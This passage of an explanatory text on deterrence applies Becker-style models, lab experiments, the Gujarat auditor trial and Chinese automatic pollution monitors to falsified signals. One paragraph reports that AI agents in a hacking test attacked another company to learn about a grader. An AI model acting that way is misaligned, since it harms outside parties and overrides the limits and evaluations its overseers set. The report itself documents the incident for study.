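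In the other theory, *cumulative prospect theory*, people also judge outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. If the factory takes its honest payoff as the reference point and counts the penalty of 40 as 90, its threshold falls from 0.2 to 10/100, or 0.1, before accounting for any distortion of probabilities. Dhami and al-Nowaihi find that, under this theory, severe penalties still deter cheating when checks are rare, even among people who regret missed opportunities to cheat.

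In both theories, aversion to risk depends on the decision weights as well as the utility function, so we can't tell which is responsible just from seeing that offenders respond to the certainty of punishment. The proofs also don't show that enormous penalties work in practice. Dhami and al-Nowaihi point to limits such as bankruptcy and public ideas of fairness, and they quote the economist Steven Levitt's argument that executions in the United States are too rare to deter a rational criminal. A checker would be unwise to cut the checking rate from 20 to 5 per cent because of a curve fitted to laboratory choices.

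### Evidence on certainty and severity

*Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013) reviews the evidence on police, imprisonment and the death penalty. Studies consistently find that police presence deters crime, whether the police add officers or deploy them differently. Lengthening already long prison sentences has at most a modest deterrent effect.

According to Klick and Mungan, David Lee and Justin McCrary found that crime responded more to the likelihood of arrest than to the expected length of sentence, sometimes by a factor of ten. But these findings are about particular changes and don't establish a general rule that penalties, including fines, hardly matter. Extra police prevent offences as well as punishing them. The extra years of a long sentence lie far in the future, whereas a fine or a lost deposit takes effect much sooner. Klick and Mungan also point out that large changes in punishment are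 rarer than changes in policing. Studies may therefore miss a real effect of severity.

Laboratory experiments can vary the certainty and severity of punishment separately. Friesen (2012), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, reports that severity deterred more than certainty. According to the 2009 working paper, Friesen recruited 139 students at the University of Queensland, who earned about 30 Australian dollars each. Their initial choices between safer and riskier lotteries showed that 83 per cent were risk-averse, 13 per cent risk-neutral and 4 per cent risk-seeking.

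The students then made 30 decisions about whether to pay to comply with a regulation. If they didn't pay, they kept the money but faced a known probability of inspection and a known fine. Unlike in Rauhut's inspection games, no human inspector could respond to their choices. Raising either the probability or the fine, with the other held constant, increased compliance.

Friesen compared the effects of inspection probability and fine size by raising the probability and lowering the fine so that the expected fine stayed the same. For example, a 20 per cent chance of a $20 fine and a 40 per cent chance of a $10 fine both cost $4 on average. In most rounds violation was profitable on average, so only risk-averse students had a reason to comply. In six of the ten comparisons from these rounds, compliance fell significantly when inspections became more likely and fines smaller. It showed no significant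 change in two and rose in the other two, though only one of the rises was statistically clear. On average, each extra percentage point of inspection probability, offset by a smaller fine, lowered the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

The students behaved broadly as Becker's theory predicts for risk-averse people who keep their gains. Those who had chosen more of the safe lotteries complied more. When the expected fine exceeded the cost of complying, changing the mix of detection probability and fine size had no consistent effect, as expected, since a risk-averse person should then comply under either mix. The experiment had too few risk-seeking students to test the theory's predictions about them.

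Friesen describes an earlier experiment by Michael Block and Vernon Gerety that compared students with prisoners in a price-fixing game. Students responded more to the size of the fine, and prisoners more to the probability of detection. A separate test with hypothetical choices found no difference between the groups' attitudes to risk, though the prisoners' behavior in the game could mean that they like risk. Friesen argues that students may be better stand-ins than prisoners for the managers who decide whether a firm complies. Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021), who study cheating, describe the overall experimental results as mixed.

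Some field evidence on firms also favours fines. In a later study by Shimshack and Ward, which Friesen cites, past fines deterred water pollution more than inspections did. They measured whether the regulator had fined any firm in the previous year, regardless of the fine's size. A fine on one plant may have shown the others that the regulator catches and punishes violators, so part of the effect may have come from a higher perceived p. The plants also reported their own pollution, so some may have responded by changing their reports rather than polluting less.

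These studies do not show that either more checks or a larger penalty is always the better choice for a checker. The laboratory result most closely matches cases where a contract states the penalty and the attacker keeps the gain even when caught. The case for more certain detection is stronger where detection cancels the gain, as when the supplier corrects a bill in time.

### The detection probability that attackers believe in

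The experimenter told Friesen's students the inspection rate, but most attackers have to guess it. Eide defines the p in Becker's formula as the offender's subjective probability of being caught and convicted. In a 1987 review quoted by Klick and Mungan, the criminologist Raymond Paternoster wrote that researchers had come to believe that deterrence, if it works, works only through the perceived certainty of punishment.

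Firms decide whether to forge a signal based on the detection probability they expect, and the actual probability then determines how much they gain or lose on average. Suppose the gas supplier detects 30 per cent of forgeries, well above the break-even probability of 20 per cent, but the factories' guesses are spread evenly between 10 and 50 per cent. A quarter of the factories guess less than 20 per cent and forge. They lose 5 each on average, but the supplier still receives false readings. If the supplier raised the actual rate to 40 per cent without the factories noticing, the same quarter would go on forging until they learned from their losses that they had guessed too low. Raising the penalty to 90 would lower the break-even probability to 10 per cent and deter all of them, provided they knew about the penalty.

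Forging rarely stops suddenly at p\*, because each factory has its own estimate of the checking rate. The share of factories that forge falls gradually as the actual rate rises. A checker who sees this gradual decline can't conclude that factories are ignoring the break-even calculation.

Announcing the detection rate helps if attackers underestimate it. In the example, a credible announcement of 30 per cent would deter the whole group. But if the supplier detects only 10 per cent of forgeries and the factories believe it detects 25 per cent, an accurate announcement would give every factory a reason to forge, because forging would have an expected payoff of 5, so the supplier should raise its actual rate before publishing it.

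A factory may stay honest because it overestimates the probability of detection or because it gives a small probability too much weight. If it thinks the probability is 25 per cent when it is 5 per cent, it will revise that belief on learning the true figure and may then start faking. A factory that already knows the figure is 5 per cent but weights it as 20 per cent when deciding may stay honest. Behaviour alone usually doesn't show which explanation is right, so it helps to ask senders how often they think they are checked.

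Attackers can also respond to a check that does not exist. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI attacked another company, largely to learn about a grader. The agents thought the grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but the version in use did not.

### False pollution readings in Gujarat

Evidence on falsified signals is scarce because researchers need to know the true value as well as the reported one. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues obtained both in a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

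Gujarat required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the customer to a more lenient one, so the auditor's gain from a false reading was mainly future business. The regulator relied on the readings but seldom had independent measurements to check them against.

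To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent independent teams to measure pollution at the same plants. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The independent teams found that 59 per cent did, so the auditors must have passed nearly nine in ten of the plants that broke the limit. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which a regulator could have noticed without visiting a plant.

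The trial covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system, while the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose them.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent teams repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
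- In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the repeat measurements.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the standard. The plants they audited then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how much emissions vary from plant to plant.) The plants that had polluted most made the largest reductions, and they were also the most likely to face severe penalties from the regulator.

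The fall in emissions matters because more honest reports alone would not have made the air cleaner. Once auditors stopped hiding violations, plants could no longer count on a cheap false reading, and some evidently found it better to cut their pollution. The regulator had always been able to punish plants, but it relied on readings that concealed most violations.

The trial is strong evidence that false reporting responds to incentives, but it can't show how much of the change came from detection, because the new system changed several incentives at once. Random assignment and central payment reduced the gain from faking (G), repeat measurements raised the detection probability (p), and accuracy pay increased what an auditor could lose. Suppose a false reading was worth 10 to an auditor, exposure would have cost 40 plus the loss of that gain, and the detection probability was 0.05. Faking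 then had an expected payoff of 7.5. Raising the detection probability to 0.25 would have made faking unprofitable, with an expected loss of 2.5. Cutting the gain to 2 and leaving detection at 0.05 would also have made it unprofitable, because the break-even probability would have fallen to 2/42, or just under 0.05.

To separate the effect of repeat measurements from that of random assignment and central payment, a trial would need one group of plants with only the first and another with only the other two. It would also have to ask auditors how likely they thought a repeat measurement was. Without such a trial, a regulator that copied only the repeat measurements could not expect the full 80 per cent reduction, because auditors who still depended on the plant for future business would have much more to gain from a false reading.

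### Automatic monitors in China

Local officials in China had reasons to report clean air, because their superiors judged them partly on air quality, and local staff helped produce the figures. The central government then introduced automatic monitors that sent their measurements to it directly. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared the pollution reported just before and just after each station switched to automatic monitoring.

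Reported concentrations of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no similar jump, so the air had probably not become dirtier on those dates. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been only about 74 per cent (1/1.35) of the true concentration. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the change, which suggests that residents had relied on the old figures when deciding whether to protect themselves.

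The 35 per cent is an estimate of the gap between the old reports and the new ones, and some of that gap may reflect poor manual measurement rather than deliberate falsification. Automation removed an easy opportunity to change the figures, which in the model is closer to a large increase in the forging cost, c, than to a higher detection probability or a larger penalty, so the estimate does not measure how officials respond to either of those.

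Automation makes faking harder only for the methods it blocks. Someone who can no longer edit a figure may still interfere with the air around the sensor, just as a factory that can't forge an authentication tag may still tamper with the meter. Repeat measurements by an independent team, like those in Gujarat, would help catch both.
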